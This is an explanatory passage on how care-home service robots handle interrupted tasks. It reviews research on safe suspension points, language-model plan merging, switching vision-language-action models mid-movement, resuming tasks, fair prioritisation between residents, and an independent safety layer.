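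| Hang a roll of tape on a rack | Only when finished | The tape has to stay lined up with the peg |

The software recognises a safe point from the state of the gripper and a count of the stages completed.

A care-home designer couldn't copy this table. A robot moving alone between two tables can stop walking anywhere, but a robot with a resident leaning on it can't. Escorting a resident needs its own safe stopping points, such as the chairs and handrails along the corridor. Switching tasks can also require more than stopping, since a robot that halts with a block in its hand still has to put it down.

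Long steps without a safe point delay urgent requests. Suppose the designer treats carrying a full glass to a resident's room as one uninterruptible step of three minutes. An alarm that arrives at a random moment during the trip waits a minute and a half on average, and up to three minutes. If the robot passes a table every 20 seconds and may leave the glass there, the longest wait falls to 20 seconds plus the time to put the glass down. An assessor can ask for the longest such wait in any step. The modes restrict only the choice of activity, and the safety layer can still halt the robot in any mode.

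### Leaving a task without leaving a danger

A robot that interrupts a task may leave a hazard behind even if it is not holding anything. Dudek (2021), in *Prudent management of interruptible tasks executed by a service robot*, gives the example of a robot that is called away after turning on a cooker. In Dudek's task manager, TaskER, the current task runs a suspension routine before the robot switches. The routine makes the situation safe, in this case by turning off the cooker.

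TaskER relies on the person who writes each task to foresee what could go wrong if the robot left it, with help from someone who knows the work. A baker, for instance, could advise that lowering the oven's temperature gives the robot time to deal with an interruption. TaskER doesn't try to work out every danger from a general model of the world, which Dudek considers very hard to build because people, animals and other robots also change the surroundings. Keeping knowledge about the work inside each task also avoids confusion when the same fact means different things in different tasks. A door that is ajar counts as closed for a robot that has to drive through it, but as open for a robot checking that a confidential room is secure.

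Each task consists of stages, which its author marks as suspendable or blocking. If the robot is due to switch tasks during a blocking stage, it continues until it reaches a suspendable one.

A separate program, the harmoniser, decides when to switch tasks. Every task sends it estimates such as the time needed to finish and the time needed to suspend. The estimates can include danger and discomfort, which rise, for example, the longer an elderly person waits for water. A task can also make these estimates for a hypothetical situation, such as the robot doing another job first. The harmoniser compares the estimates and decides whether to continue the current task, switch to another or, if the robot is idle, start one. It repeats the comparison at regular intervals and whenever a request arrives or an estimate changes. A new decision replaces the previous one if the robot has not yet carried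 that one out.

The time needed to suspend a task can affect whether the robot should suspend it or finish it first. Suppose the robot is boiling water, which will take two more minutes. Turning off the cooker and moving the pan takes half a minute, and reheating the water later takes three. If a visitor wants a newspaper, the robot should finish, because suspending would deliver the newspaper only a minute and a half earlier and add three and a half minutes of work. If a resident has fallen, the minute and a half matters far more. For ordinary errands, this is the same comparison as in the rule for when a switch is worthwhile.

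Dudek built two systems with TaskER. One ran simple tasks with detailed scheduling estimates on TIAGo, a mobile robot. The other ran a complex task with simple estimates on Velma, a mobile robot with manipulating arms. The task types in the thesis include guiding a person and attending to someone who has fallen, and a care home has to plan for conflicts between the two. Dudek ran both robots through typical scenarios and checked their behaviour against the requirements set at the start. These demonstrations are evidence that one design can serve different robots and scheduling rules. They provide little evidence of how often a task's author would forget a danger, and such omissions are the main weakness of a design that relies on authors to foresee dangers.

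### Merging new steps into the current plan

Many recent robots use a language model to plan. The usual way to handle a new request is to give the model the old plan and the new instruction and have it rewrite the rest of the plan. But in 84 of 120 cases tested by Zhang and colleagues, one such method dropped or reordered steps the robot had already committed to.

CIRRA gives the language model much less freedom. Rules determine where new steps may go, and the model judges only whether they conflict with the steps around them and which permitted position is best. For a request that isn't an emergency, it works like this:

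1. The language model checks that the instruction identifies one skill and one place. If not, the robot asks a question and offers a few possible answers.
2. The model translates the instruction into steps, each with an object and a place.
3. The software uses the current step's mode to find the earliest point at which the plan may change.
4. The software divides the remaining plan into visits, each of which starts with a journey, and looks for the first visit to the right place.
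5. If that visit already includes the requested step, the robot doesn't add it again. Otherwise the software lists every position in the visit where the step could go.
6. The model rejects the whole visit if the new step conflicts with something in it, and the software tries the next visit to the same place. If there is no conflict, the model scores the positions and the software takes the best.

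Suppose the robot plans to go to the kitchen, wipe a tray, load it with cups, and take it to the lounge. A cook asks it to put napkins on the tray. The robot could do this before wiping the tray, between wiping and loading it, or after loading it. The model should choose one of the last two positions. It can't remove the cups from the plan or send the robot to the lounge first. If no visit suits the new step, the request joins the queue.

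Zhang and colleagues tested the decisions on 120 written episodes set in a simulated eight-room house. In each episode, an instruction arrives while a task is under way. The correct response was to merge in 40 episodes, queue in 47, ask in 21 and act at once in 12. With Qwen3-8B, a small language model, CIRRA chose correctly in 74.2% of episodes. Reflexion, the best of the methods that rewrite the plan, was correct in 44.2%, only 5 percentage points more than a program that always queues the request.

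Of CIRRA's 31 errors, 28 started in the translation of the instruction, and the other three came from the model detecting a conflict where there was none. The model translated only 43 of the 120 instructions exactly, and on those CIRRA chose correctly 93% of the time. Most of the errors led to an unnecessary question instead of a wrong action.

The conflict check had mixed effects. In episodes where merging was correct, CIRRA merged 75% of the time, and every resulting plan was free of conflicts and had the new steps in the right place. Without the check, only 47.5% of these episodes ended in a fully correct plan. The check raised the score on waste-handling tasks by 40 points, mainly by stopping the robot from carrying items together when it shouldn't. But it lowered the score on fetching tasks by 30 points, because the small model also rejected deliveries that the robot could safely have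 combined.

Some of CIRRA's lead over rival methods comes from how Zhang and colleagues built the test. They wrote the correct answers using the same principles that the software follows. CIRRA scored 100% when given perfect translations, which confirms that it follows those principles but not that the principles are right. For example, "The kitchen recycling goes out too" counts as unclear because "out" isn't the name of a room, so the correct answer is to ask for clarification, although a human helper would probably know where the bins are. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the rival methods for this test, some of which were designed for other jobs, such as planning trips. Several produce a flat list of steps, which the scoring can count as queueing even where merging was intended.

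A larger language model narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues also tried simply describing the situation to the model and asking which of the four responses was right.

| Language model | CIRRA | Asking the model directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 43.3% | 22.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 87.5% | 4.1 points |

With the largest of the three, the difference is five episodes out of 120. The best current models are considerably stronger than Qwen3-32B, so the structure may add little to their choice of response. The structure is still useful because asking directly gives only the response, and the robot then needs a plan. CIRRA's rules guarantee that the old steps stay in the plan and in the same order, however good the model is.

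Zhang and colleagues then ran CIRRA on a Unitree G1 humanoid that worked at two tables. They ran each of five task combinations 25 times, giving the new instruction at a different point each time. They excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object. CIRRA chose the right response in 95.6% of the 125 trials, compared with 77.2% for the best rival. It interrupted the current step at the right moment in every trial, while no rival averaged more than 51.6%.

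The perfect score for timing mostly shows that the software followed its own table, because the researchers had assigned each step its mode by hand and the mode also defined the right moment. None of the rivals had been built to take the modes into account. The result still supports writing the modes down and having ordinary software enforce them, since general planning methods got the timing wrong about half the time. In the hardest combination, the robot had to merge a step into a visit that came after another journey. CIRRA produced a fully correct plan in 84% of these trials, and the rivals did so in 40% to 48%.

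### Switching a learned movement halfway

CIRRA treats each skill as a unit that the software can pause. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, can perform many tasks with one neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Changing the instruction often fails to redirect a robot that is already moving, although in principle it should be enough.

In tests, robots that got a new instruction halfway through a task dropped what they were holding, ignored the instruction, or stopped moving. In *SwitchVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace these failures to the training examples, each of which pairs one instruction with one complete performance of the task. The examples may include a hand holding a box of biscuits and an instruction to put a lemon on a plate, but never the two together.

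Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, measured how much the instruction matters at each point in a movement. They kept the camera view fixed, swapped the instruction, and compared the movements the model produced. In all three models they tested, the effect of the swap shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its original size as the hand approached an object, even though the new words still changed how the model represented the text internally. All ten instructions could send the hand to the right object from the starting position, but only one could do so just before some grasps.

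Wang and colleagues call a position a "task island" if the robot can't start a particular task from it, even though it does that task reliably from the usual starting position. The robot can be on a task island even after finishing its first task, because the arm may end up somewhere the second task never starts. After the robot had completed a task, its success rate on the next one ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on which task came first. The rate was generally lowest when the first task left the hand pointing in the wrong direction.

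SwitchVLA is trained to handle a change of instruction partway through a task. The model learns to predict whether the robot's hand is touching an object, and it moves in one of three ways. If the instruction hasn't changed, it carries on. If the instruction changes while the hand is touching something, it reverses its recent movements to put the object back. If the instruction changes while the hand is free, it moves to the usual starting position of the new task. Li and colleagues made the training examples for the last two behaviours from existing demonstrations, by running some backwards and adding direct paths to the new starting positions, so they didn't have to record people switching between every pair of tasks.

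They compared SwitchVLA with π0, an existing model of the same kind, in simulation and on two pairs of real robot arms.

| Setting | Model | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Simulation | SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |
| Real arms, first station | π0 | 97.9% | 50.1% | 0% | 32.0% |
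| Real arms, first station | SwitchVLA | 95.9% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 75.0% |
| Real arms, second station | π0 | 100% | 75.0% | 0% | 64.6% |
| Real arms, second station | SwitchVLA | 100% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 94.4% |

A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the second task and handled the first object the way SwitchVLA learns to. This favours SwitchVLA, although a robot that drops the first object has failed by any sensible standard. Errors also accumulate across tasks. When the researchers repeatedly interrupted the real robot during a chain of six tasks, it completed the whole chain in 54.2% of trials.

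Wang and colleagues leave the trained model as it is. Their method, Causeway, takes a suitable starting position from the demonstrations of the new task and calculates a small change to the model's internal signals that would make the model move the arm towards that position. Once the arm is close enough, this correction stops and the model does the task normally. The next table gives success without and with the correction. The simulated switches in the middle column came at step 60, when the robot was already holding an object in about 60% of trials. On the real arm, the switches came just before the grasp.

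| Model | During the approach | Around the grasp | After the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 29.9% → 60.9% | 22.9% → 60.4% | 25.1% → 63.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 5.1% → 77.2% | 2.9% → 60.5% | 2.2% → 55.9% |
| GR00T N1.5, simulated | 14.6% → 67.2% | 11.8% → 43.3% | 3.4% → 32.0% |
| π0.5, real arm | 42.9% → 100% | 14.3% → 94.3% | 17.1% → 82.9% |

Each figure for the real arm comes from only 35 trials, but the simulations used 5,112 trials per model. The improvement appeared in all three models at every stage. While the arm is returning, the correction more than doubles the time the model takes to compute each group of movements.

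Causeway has a serious drawback for a care home. If the hand is holding an object that the new task doesn't need, the return begins by opening the gripper. This may be harmless with a block on a table, but it could spill a glass of water onto a resident's lap. SwitchVLA's reversal is gentler. The robot can put a cup back where it was, but it can't undo pouring water, and someone may have moved into the arm's path.

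*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) also reverses the arm's movements, but with ordinary software. One copy of the model controls the robot while a second copy listens, and the second takes over if a new instruction calls for action. Before the new task begins, the software plays the arm's stored recent movements backwards until the arm is in its initial position. A humanoid robot switched tasks successfully in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model treated the instruction as conversation and answered it without acting. The result can't be compared with the other two because it combines all stages of the task and the researchers tested no rival method. Running two copies of the model also takes more computing power.

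For a robot that already has a vision-language-action model, the simplest precaution is to switch only at safe points and to return the arm to a known starting position, which an ordinary motion controller can do, before the model receives the new instruction. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a hand-designed path restored success to 73.7%, compared with 64.5% for Causeway with the same model. But the success rate with the hand-designed path was also low after a completed task, at 48%, partly because finishing the first task can move objects that the second one needs.

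### Returning to the interrupted task

Suppose the robot has helped the resident into a chair and answered the alarm. To continue the escort, it needs a record of what it was doing. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a record should contain: the active and suspended goals, their priorities, which robot has which job, what is already complete, and any rules people have given along the way. In the care home, the record would also include where the resident is sitting, when her appointment starts, and whether anyone has told the therapist about the delay.

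The record describes the moment of interruption, so the robot has to check what may have changed since then. The resident may have walked on alone, or a nurse may have taken her. Dudek's manager updates a waiting task's plan before restarting the task, and ends the task if it is no longer possible or useful. The updated plan has to allow for people having finished part of the job themselves. The robot also has to check its resources, because it may have put the glass down somewhere or used up the charge it needed for the rest of the trip.

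The record should also separate what the robot has tried from what it has achieved. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for humanoid robots that counts a step as completed only when observations confirm the result. The planner stores the overall goal, the finished parts and the remaining work, so a person can change the destination while the robot is walking without making it start again. In 164 simulated service episodes, it completed both the task and the interaction in 84.8% with one vision-language model and 91.5% with another, 9.8 and 18.9 percentage points more than the corresponding baselines. On a physical Unitree G1, it passed 92% of trials of single abilities but 63.3% of complete tasks.

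A new request can also arrive while the robot is handling an earlier interruption. For example, it may stop escorting someone to an appointment to fetch water, then stop fetching water to answer an alarm. The simplest rule is to resume the most recently suspended task first, so the robot would fetch the water and then return to the escort. That may be the wrong order if the appointment has become urgent. The robot can avoid this mistake by scoring all its suspended tasks again after each interruption.

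*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well simulated robots recover from interruptions. In its benchmark, PIFR, a robot looks for a series of objects or places in a building. In some tests, a second series interrupts the first once or twice. In others, a third series also interrupts the second. The robot always finishes its current search before switching. The benchmark also specifies which series has priority and repeats the next instruction when the robot returns to the old series. PIFR therefore doesn't test whether a robot can choose between tasks or remember what it was doing.

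The table gives the success rate of searches made immediately after the robot returns to an interrupted series. MTU3D is the best existing method in the paper's tests. PIFR-Rank, the paper's own method, extends the same approach by giving extra weight to these returns in training. The three datasets describe the targets differently.

| Dataset | Method | One interruption | Two in turn | One inside another |
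|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D (descriptions of particular objects) | MTU3D | 23.0% | 20.0% | 15.1% |
| SG3D | PIFR-Rank | 31.4% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| OVON (types of object) | MTU3D | 56.1% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| OVON | PIFR-Rank | 49.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| GOAT (types, descriptions or pictures) | MTU3D | 61.1% | 54.0% | 48.0% |
| GOAT | PIFR-Rank | 58.2% | 55.0% | 60.0% |

These rates are low, but interruption is probably not the main cause, since the robots had trouble finding things whether or not anyone had interrupted them. With one interruption, MTU3D succeeded in 52.8% of all its searches on the GOAT dataset and in 61.1% of those that followed a return. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same series without interruptions, so the results can't separate the effect of interruption from the difficulty of the search.

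Nested interruptions had no consistent effect either. When one interruption occurred inside another on the SG3D dataset, PIFR-Rank succeeded in 1.9% of searches after returning to the inner series and 24.5% after returning to the original one. On OVON, the two rates were 50.5% and 49.5%.

In MAGMA-Bench, the robot's planner gets less help and has to keep track of suspended work itself, for example when a person tells it to stop one job, do another and continue the first one later. The planner is a language model that directs one to three simulated robots by calling ready-made skills, some of which may still be running when a new instruction arrives. Bernat and colleagues built 1,254 episodes from 99 tasks and examined what happened to suspended work in the episodes with several robots.

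| Model | Interruptions after which it wrongly reassigned or cancelled a robot | Suspended jobs it resumed and completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-SOL | 0% | 12 of 21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.9% | none |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for these tasks | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 0 of 12 |

GPT-6.1-SOL, a recent OpenAI model, still failed to complete 9 of the 21 jobs. With so few cases, its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 76%. The small Qwen model's training examples included interruptions, and it completed 67.6% of the single-robot tasks when nothing went wrong. A planner can therefore do well on uninterrupted work and still abandon every job it suspends, so an assessor should count resumed tasks separately.

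Bernat and colleagues also examined how the record affects the planner's choices. Giving gpt-oss-20b only the last eight messages, instead of the full history, cut its success rate on uninterrupted tasks from 5.7% to 1.0%. An accurate list of remaining and completed goals improved its results. But when a second copy of the model wrote that record, the results were worse than with the full history alone, because the planner couldn't recover from what the record left out. The care-home robot would be safer if ordinary software saved the suspended task and ticked off its steps as the sensors confirmed them, so that the language model only had to read the list.

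## Choosing between people who ask at the same time

In the earlier calculation, each minute of delay added 10 points to the total for the escort and 6 for the water. The two tasks serve different residents, so ranking the tasks also ranks the people. When the robot brings the water first, one woman reaches her appointment seven minutes later so that another can take her medicine twenty minutes sooner. The total falls, but the woman with the appointment gets none of the benefit. If one resident had asked for both, the points would describe her own preferences, and she would accept a longer wait for one task in return for a shorter wait for the other.

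This happens even if the software has no information about who is asking. Smith's rule divides the harm from each minute of delay by the task's duration, so a resident who needs 20 minutes for the walk scores 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, while one who covers the same corridor in eight minutes scores 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The frailer resident therefore goes second whenever the two ask together, even though a minute of delay harms both equally. The designer can prevent this by giving every escort the same standard duration when the robot compares people, though the total harm from delay will then be higher.

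### First come, fixed rank or need

A robot can serve people in the order they ask without knowing anything private about them, and anyone in the queue can check that it has kept to the order. This puts people at a disadvantage if they ask late with a serious need, or can't ask early because they can't reach a call button. Booking ahead settles some conflicts before the robot sets off. *Dynamic User Task Scheduling for Mobile Robots* (Coltin, Veloso and Ventura, 2015) describes office robots that took requests through a web page and planned a schedule from them. Booking suits planned needs such as a physiotherapy appointment, but it can't help with unexpected ones such as a spilled drink.

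A fixed rank, such as nurses before residents and residents before visitors, is just as quick to apply. It also takes into account that a nurse usually knows more about the residents than the robot does. But people with a lower rank always have to wait for those above them, and a nurse's request for napkins would come before a resident's request for help to the toilet. Ranking requests by who benefits works better than ranking them by who asks, since the glass of water a nurse asks for is for a resident.

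In a private home, the robot's main user may rank highest. *COMMET* (2025) covers the case where a second person gives the robot a command during a task. The software prompts GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with five earlier cases and instructions to resolve the new conflict as the main user would prefer, considering how serious the situation is. This method does not take the second person's preferences into account.

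Serving the greatest need first fits the purpose of a care home best, but it requires the most information, much of it medical, and favours people who are good at describing their needs. Someone with a modest need may also wait all day while more serious requests keep arriving. A credit for waiting prevents this. Suppose the software scores need from 0 to 10 and adds 0.2 for each minute of waiting. After 20 minutes, a resident who wants help finding her glasses, with a need of 2, has the same score as a new request with a need of 6. The credit must never raise a request above an emergency.

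### Negotiating inside one robot

The rules so far come from the designer or the staff, whereas negotiated precedence uses the users' opinions about who should go first. In Memon, Filippone and colleagues' *RobEthiChor* (2026), two robots negotiate on behalf of their users when both need the same resource, such as a lift. In tests on real robots, the pairs agreed in more than 73% of scenarios, after 0.67 seconds on average. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) has a single robot conduct both sides of the negotiation.

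In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy. Both have filled in a profile in an app, rating from 1 to 5 how much precedence each kind of person should get. A profile applies to everybody, including its owner.

| Give precedence to | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
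| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The software makes offers for each user in turn. An offer contains the user's goal and one or more of the conditions that apply to them, and each new offer reveals one more condition. The software then takes the other user's side and calculates:

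advantage = score of the conditions in the offer − score of all the receiver's own conditions

Both scores are sums of the receiver's rankings. The receiver accepts if the advantage is above zero. With Alice and Bob, the negotiation takes two steps:

1. Bob interrupted, so the first offer is his, and it reveals that he is elderly. By Alice's ranking that scores 2. Her child and her urgent need score 4 + 3 = 7. The advantage is 2 − 7 = −5, so the software rejects the offer on her behalf.
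2. The software makes a counter-offer for Alice that reveals only the child. By Bob's ranking the child scores 5 and his own age scores 4. The advantage is 1, so the software accepts for him. Alice keeps the robot, and her urgent need never has to come up.

If one side has nothing more to reveal and nobody has accepted, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. An emergency covered by law or safety rules overrides the negotiation at any point.

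Each comparison uses only one person's numbers, so the software never has to compare Alice's 5 with Bob's 5, and a user who gives everyone high marks gains no advantage. This avoids part of the difficulty of putting different people's goals on a common scale. The robot protects privacy mainly by never telling either user about the other's conditions and by deleting the losing user's data as soon as the negotiation ends. The gradual disclosure protects privacy less than it seems to, because the robot holds both complete profiles from the start.

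The method still puts some people at a disadvantage. Someone whose only condition is crowd anxiety scores 1 under Bob's ranking, lower than anyone with another listed condition. People score nothing for a condition that isn't on the list or that they prefer to keep private.

The rule also gives odd results when the two profiles disagree. Suppose two users each rank the other's condition above their own. Whoever interrupts makes the first offer, the other accepts, and the interrupter gets the robot. If both instead rank their own condition higher, neither accepts, and the person who already has the robot keeps it. In both cases the result depends on who arrived first, although the two people's needs are the same whatever the order.

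The order in which people's conditions are revealed can affect who gets the robot. Suppose Bob has the robot and Alice interrupts. If her first offer reveals the child, it scores 5 against Bob's 4 and she gets the robot. If it reveals her urgent need instead, it scores 3. Bob has one condition, so under the published stopping rule the negotiation ends there and he keeps the robot. An assessor should ask how the software chooses which condition to reveal first.

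### What the test establishes

Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 possible pairs. They ran each pair twice, once with each user as the interrupter, for a total of 90 cases. They had worked out the expected winner of each case by hand. The software, running with a simulated TIAGo robot, chose the expected winner in all 90.

The expected answers came from the same profiles and rules that the software used, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, but not whether the rules are fair. The outcome was also the same whichever user had the robot first, so, given how the rule treats disagreement, most of the pairs were probably easy cases in which both profiles favoured the same person. The two-robot version ended without agreement in up to 27% of its scenarios, so the fallback rule may decide many conflicts in practice.

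The decision speed is adequate. In separate runs with random rankings, a decision took about 1.0 second with ten kinds of condition, a tenth of them active, and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds with a hundred kinds, all active. Loading the interrupter's data takes about one second of this time.

Reichert and colleagues reply that simulation is the normal step before trials on a physical robot, and that they had to invent the profiles so they would know the correct answers. That is a reasonable defence of the test as a check for programming errors. They propose to collect real profiles next and to study how people react to a robot that decides this way. Until someone does that study, nobody knows whether a real person in Bob's position would accept the decision made on his behalf.

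### Small claims, grave claims and false claims

Adding up the ranks lets several lesser claims outweigh one grave claim. Alice ranks health conditions highest, at 5, but a parent in a hurry scores 4 + 3 = 7 and goes ahead of a person whose only condition is poor health. The problem gets worse when conditions overlap, because the sum can count one need twice. For example, an elderly person who walks with difficulty may count as both elderly and disabled. The auction described earlier had a similar flaw, since it counted distance three times.

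Reichert and colleagues say the sum is inspired by utilitarianism, which judges an action by the total good it does. They also note that emergencies bypass the negotiation. But a serious need that falls short of an emergency can still be outweighed by several lesser ones. A designer could instead compare each person's most serious condition first and use their other conditions only to break a tie. By Alice's ranking, the person in poor health would then take priority over the parent, 5 to 4.

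False claims are another weakness. Suppose Bob pretends to have a health condition and an urgent need, and the software reveals these before his age. By Alice's ranking, his claims score 5 + 3 = 8 against her 7, so Bob gets the robot. Reichert and colleagues answer that the robot accepts only predefined kinds of emergency. It verifies some of them, for example by scanning a boarding pass when someone claims to be late for a flight, and infers others from its sensors. Otherwise, they assume that users cooperate and leave deliberate deception to future work. In a care home, staff could enter residents' conditions for them. This would stop most false claims but give the staff's view of each resident more weight than the resident's own.

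The designers' values also affect the robot's choice through the list of conditions, because users can rank only what is on it. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that ethicists or groups of users help write the list. Two members of that team, Autili and Memon, see a deeper problem. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), they and their colleagues argue that ethical preferences change with the situation and that people can interpret the same stated preference differently. For example, people could disagree about whether Alice's 4 for a small child applies to a healthy ten-year-old. Autili, Memon and colleagues note that existing negotiation methods assume well-defined preferences that fit on one scale. They want designers to specify how the robot collects and revises preferences, and which limits no preference can override, instead of fixing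 one set of values in advance.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

A robot that plans with a language model could also let the model decide who goes first. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as the controllers of a simulated household robot in 750 scored episodes. In one, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is because she is still checking some plans. Arthur then asks the robot to pass him the notebook so he can look up a departure time. The robot fails if it simply obeys either of them. To succeed, it must leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading the notebook where it lies.

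Every leading model did worst in the set of 100 episodes about managing several people. GPT-6 Astra scored highest there, at 77%, compared with 83.5% across all episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 71% there and 82.0% across all episodes. The residents were simulated, and each episode had only one outcome scored as correct where real families might accept several, so some failures may have been defensible choices.

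The models were much better at applying a rule of precedence they had been given. Kim and colleagues reversed the household customs in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven models had passed a total of 57 of these tests under the original customs, and they passed 56 of the 57 under the reversed ones. Current models therefore follow a written rule well, but this result also means they would follow a bad rule just as well.

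A model given no rule for choosing between people may still consistently favour one kind of person. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three older OpenAI models to order two deliveries to people who lived equally far away. One recipient complained often and the other rarely. The instructions were to take account of the information about the recipients, which was only their complaint rates, but didn't specify whether frequent complainers should go first or last. Each model consistently put one recipient first, but the models differed over which one. (The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which model favoured whom.)

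Their remedy is a filter that randomises such information before the model receives it. Suppose the filter passes on the true complaint record 70% of the time and the opposite record 30% of the time. Their theorem implies that a person's record can change that person's expected wait by a factor of at most 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. At 50% each, the record makes no difference, so the designer might as well leave it out. The method suits facts that should not matter, like complaints, but it would do harm if it hid a fact that should matter, like a resident being unable to stand for long.

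### How people judge a robot that makes them wait

A fair decision can still annoy the person it delays. Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal studied this in *You're delaying my task?!* (2022), and Carter and other colleagues followed up in 2024 with a study of a robot that interleaves tasks for several users. According to Reichert and colleagues' summary of the two studies, people accept an interruption more readily when the robot presents it as a benefit to another user. In the earlier study, the length of the detour also affected how people judged the robot.

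People seem to be less forgiving of a detour that serves nobody. *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot* reports three online surveys in which 264 people in total watched videos of a robot leaving its task to explore. They saw the detours as curiosity but rated the robot less competent for them. If the care-home robot leaves the resident without explaining why, she may well judge it the same way. It should say that someone else needs help and how long it expects to be away, without naming the other person or their condition. An explanation doesn't make it safe to leave her standing, so the robot still has to reach a safe point first.

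The robot can also ask people before it decides. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a survey about a robot with mail to deliver that meets a person at a lift too small for both. Eight respondents ranked four behaviours in 12 versions of the scene. If the mail was urgent, they preferred the robot to explain this and ask whether the person was in a hurry, even if the person used a wheelchair. If it wasn't urgent, they wanted the robot to give way. Eight people are too few to settle a policy, but asking is easy to try. The robot could ask the resident whether she minds waiting while it fetches a medicine. Some residents will agree out of politeness or because they haven't understood, so consent should not be the only safeguard.

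### When the robot interrupts someone to ask

If the robot asks a nurse to choose between two residents, it interrupts the nurse. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues tested whether better timing reduces the harm from interruptions in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018). Forty-two people assembled wooden structures, with breaks in between, while a robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building. The robot interrupted a third of the participants at random moments. For another third, software used the camera picture to estimate whether the person was free, and for the rest, a hidden human operator chose the moment.

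| | Random | Software | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions that came during building work | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per participant (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the person helped, if interrupted while building (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating for timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Better timing did not significantly increase the number of tasks people completed, counting both their own and the robot's. When the robot interrupted at random, it made more requests, but people ignored more of them, and the two effects cancelled out. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

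The robot's own work clearly benefited only when the human operator chose the moment to interrupt. When the software chose, people ignored fewer requests and helped sooner than with random timing, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Participants still rated the software-timed robot as significantly more considerate than the randomly timed one. Good timing is also partly a matter of opinion. The two people who took turns as operator had the same instructions, but one never interrupted during building work and the other sometimes did.

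Banerjee and colleagues caution that mental work may suffer more from interruption than building with wooden blocks. A later experiment, *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025), is consistent with this. When a robot handed objects directly to people who were busy typing, their typing suffered, and all of them preferred it to put the object on the table. A nurse writing up a medication record is doing work more like typing than building with blocks, so unless the matter is urgent, the robot should put its question on her screen and apply the house rule if she hasn't answered by the time it has to choose.

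## Keeping people safe when the robot changes activity

The rules so far decide which task the care-home robot does next and for whom, but they don't stop it if somebody steps in front of it. If a designer added "keep clear of people" to the list of activities and gave it a high score, the robot would usually behave well, but another activity could still score higher and be chosen instead.

### Why protection should not be a bidder

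Suppose the robot adds up ratings for driving on and for stopping, as it does when it votes on directions. A person in the corridor adds 100 points to stopping. The escort task adds 40 points to driving on, the medicine task adds 35, and the low battery adds 30 because the charger is in the same direction. Driving on wins by 105 to 100, although no single task outweighs the person. The designer could raise the 100 to 1,000, but this works only until somebody adds more tasks or changes the scale of the scores.

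Even if the score for avoiding people were always the highest, the program that chooses between tasks could still fail. It may freeze, work from an old camera picture or contain a mistake. If it freezes while the robot is moving at 0.8 metres a second, and the motors keep following its last command, the robot will keep moving without recalculating the score for avoiding people. The program can't be relied on to detect the fault, because the part that should detect it may have frozen too.

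A strict ranking solves the first problem but not the second. *Behavior coordination for self-adaptive robots using constraint-based configuration* (Molina and Santamaria, 2021) describes software that decides which behaviours a robot should have active. On the paper's aerial robots, requests from the task planner have priority 1, those from the human operator 2 and those from the safety monitor 3. The robot follows the request with the highest number, or the newest if there is a tie. If the planner requests following a path and the safety monitor requests landing, the robot lands, however many requests the planner makes.

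But all three sources send their requests to the same coordinator, so if it crashes, the safety monitor's request has no effect. The rule for ties could also be dangerous when two safety requests conflict. If the monitor requests a hover because someone is standing below, then a landing because the battery is low, the newer request takes priority and the robot lands on the person. The ranking is a good way to order requests, but the robot also needs protection that still works if the coordinator fails.

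### A layer outside the choice

That protection is the safety layer, which sits between the chooser and the motors. It has its own processor and preferably its own sensors. In the care-home robot, it could repeat these steps a hundred times a second:

1. Measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot's actual speed.
2. Work out the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time.
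3. Pass on the chooser's command if it is below that limit, and reduce it if it isn't.
4. Bring the robot to a stop if the chooser has sent nothing new for a tenth of a second.
5. After a stop, hold the robot still until the way is clear or, if it may have touched someone, until a member of staff releases it.

The layer can be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly because it doesn't compare the medicine with the appointment. But it has to report what it has done to the chooser. Otherwise the chooser may mistake a safety stop for a blocked corridor and plan a detour, or it may keep commanding full speed, so that the robot lurches forward when the layer releases it.

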